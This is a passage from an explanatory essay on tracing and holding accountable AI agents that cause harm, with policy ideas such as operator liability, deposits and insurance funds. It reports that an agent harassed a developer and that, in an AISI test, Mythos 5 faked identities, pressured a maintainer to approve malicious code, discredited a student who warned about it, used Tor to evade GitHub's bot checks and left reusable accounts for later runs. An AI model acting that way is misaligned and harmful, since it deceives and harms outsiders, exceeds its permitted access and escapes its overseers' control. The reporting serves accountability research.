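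Shambaugh knew that his opponent was an agent but not who ran it. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), that became known only when the operator came forward. The agent was a copy of the open-source agent OpenClaw. It had its own accounts and switched between models from several companies, and Shambaugh observed that none of those companies knew everything it was doing. The operator then deleted the virtual machine and the server, which stopped the agent but probably also destroyed some of the best evidence.

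A more serious incident in July shows what an operator can find out when it does have records. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was testing several models with a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It had left internet access on and disabled the developers' safeguards against hacking to see the models' full abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

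In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities, and used them to pressure one of the maintainers to approve the code.

The people targeted had very little information about who or what was attacking them. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the proposed change contained malware, and that the agent tried to discredit him from a separate fake account. Demir assumed the attacker was human and learned only later that it was an AI agent, according to iTnews' *How a Texas student blew the whistle on a rogue AI*.

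GitHub, which hosted the project, had account names, but they did not belong to real people. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* adds that the agent used anonymisation tools to get past bot checks when it created the accounts. One agent also left instructions for reusing its accounts, and agents in later runs found and used them, so an account did not correspond to a single agent.

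AISI traced the activity through its own monitoring and records. On 28 July its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, the anonymity network. The agent had used Tor, which disguised it from GitHub, to get round some of the site's restrictions. Staff opened the record of that run and found the malicious code proposal. Within an hour of the alert they had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

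They then searched the messages from all 122 runs, more than 212,000 according to The Record, with software and by hand. The transcripts let them assign each action to a particular run and model. AISI notified GitHub and worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind and to contact the users involved. GitHub suspended the fake personas, according to a Reuters story carried by Carrier Management (2026).

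An agent ID or a signature would probably not have led GitHub to AISI sooner. An agent that invents people has no reason to sign its requests honestly. AISI's network could not have added signatures either, since a gateway can't change a request inside an encrypted Tor connection. The network could have blocked Tor, or most of the internet. AISI now plans tighter network controls and monitoring that can stop a run in progress.

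### Traced, but to whose fault?

AISI identified the model, the exact run and the operator, which was AISI itself. That is about as complete as tracing gets, but it didn't settle who was at fault.

Some of the responsibility lies with the test. AISI left the internet open and did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going out of bounds. But nobody told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone, and it sometimes behaved this way even when it had the instructions it needed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) emphasises that the model was running without its cyber safeguards and that its testers had deliberately given it internet access.

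The transcripts are better evidence of what the agent did than of why. AISI can't yet be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. The smaller model that summarises Mythos 5's reasoning once appeared to refuse to continue, and The Record notes that Anthropic's own research has found such records of reasoning often inaccurate. A legal test that depends on what an agent "intended" would therefore be difficult to apply, even if someone had traced the agent well.

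It is also unclear whether anyone will face legal consequences. The Record asked the Cabinet Office, which oversees AISI, whether anyone had contacted the police about possible offences under Britain's Computer Misuse Act and whether the people affected were considering legal action. The Cabinet Office did not immediately reply.

### Making the operator pay

Less tracing would be needed if operators had to pay for the damage their agents do, whether or not the operators were careless. A victim would have to find the operator but would not need the user's name or an explanation of the model's behaviour. In the GitHub incident, AISI would compensate the maintainer for lost time and could then argue with Anthropic about sharing the cost. For a company's cloud agent, Web Bot Auth already provides roughly the information this rule requires.

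The rule is attractive because the operator can add spending limits, monitoring and confirmation steps, which neither a victim nor most users can do. The operator can also pass a claim on to a customer who deliberately told the agent to do harm, if it has kept the account records. But the rule would lead operators to charge more and refuse more tasks, including many harmless ones.

Liability also works badly when operators can hide. Suppose an agent causes $1,000 of harm and victims can trace its operator in one case out of four. The operator expects to pay only $250 per incident, so it has too little reason to prevent them. To restore the full incentive, a court would have to award H/q, where H is the harm and q is the chance of tracing the operator. That is $4,000 here, and $100,000 if victims trace only one operator in a hundred. Few individuals running an open-source agent could pay $100,000,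 and it would be a harsh penalty for the one who was traced.

Operator liability means an investigator only has to trace an agent to the company that runs it, not to the person behind it, but some tracing is still necessary. The hardest case is still a hobbyist who runs an agent on a rented server under a false name. The hobbyist is also the operator, so a rule that limits tracing to the operator doesn't protect their privacy.

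### Deposits and insurance

A deposit can provide accountability without identifying anyone. In the case of the agent that kept booking and cancelling hotel rooms, the hotel could hold $50 for each booking and keep it after a late cancellation, without finding out whose agent it was. A payment system could in principle let agents leave such deposits anonymously.

The deposit has to be large enough to make misconduct unprofitable on average. This requires cD > g, where g is the gain from misconduct, c is the probability that the site catches it, and D is the deposit the site keeps if it does. For a gain of $10 and a one-in-two chance of getting caught, the deposit must exceed $20. A fraud worth $2,000 would require more than $4,000 at the same odds, and hardly any honest customer would deposit that much to visit a website.

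Deposits also burden people with little money, and they tempt site operators to find violations where there were none, so someone independent would have to settle disputes. An open-source project could ask newcomers for a $50 deposit before reading their code. This would make fake accounts expensive, but the project would probably lose many student volunteers like Demir.

Operators could buy insurance for larger losses. The insurer would compensate victims and charge careless operators more, but it would still have to know that one of its customers' agents caused the loss. When nobody can establish that, victims could be compensated from a fund that operators jointly pay into. British motor insurers do something similar through the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates victims of drivers who were never found.

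Such a fund might be cheap. If ten million agents are in use and untraced ones cause 1,000 valid claims a year averaging $500, the cost is five cents per agent, before administration. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has published a reliable count of such claims. The victim would also have to show that an agent was responsible. A hit-and-run clearly involves a car, but Demir couldn't tell an agent from a human hacker. A fund that covered all anonymous online harm would avoid this problem, but agent operators would reasonably object to paying for it.

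None of these schemes prevents harm that money can't repair, such as the release of stolen medical records. Checking the action itself can sometimes help. The malicious code in the GitHub incident failed because people inspected it, which would have worked equally well against a human attacker whose account had a clean record.

### What would settle the question

The next rulings in Amazon's case could answer part of this question. Amazon alleges in its amended complaint that information from Perplexity's own servers contradicted what the company had told the appeal court. If Amazon proves that Perplexity controlled Comet's visits more closely than the judges believed, the court will have to decide how much control makes the company the actor. A decision on the contract claims would show whether a site can hold an agent's maker to terms that its customers accepted. A tort case by someone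 with no contract would be even more informative, since that person has the fewest alternatives.

Courts don't collect the evidence needed to show whether, in practice, accountability requires tracing an agent to a person or company. Researchers could gather several hundred complaints about agents from shops, payment companies and code-sharing sites, and record for each whether investigators reached the product, the operator, the account or the person, how long that took, and whether the victim was compensated. If victims did about as well when tracing stopped at the operator as when it reached the person, there would be little reason to make users identify themselves to every site. Researchers would have to separate small purchases from fraud and harassment, because investigators try harder when more is at stake.

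Complaints alone would miss cases in which nobody suspected an agent. Operators could find some of those by searching their own records. AISI has begun doing this with about 40,000 samples from past tests, according to The Record. Commercial operators could let independent auditors search a random sample of ordinary sessions.

A payment network could also test delegation tokens by requiring them for a random half of agent purchases and comparing the number of disputes in each half, how long they took to resolve and who ended up paying. If tokens mostly moved the cost of mistakes from operators to customers, they would have made purchases easier to trace without making operators more accountable.
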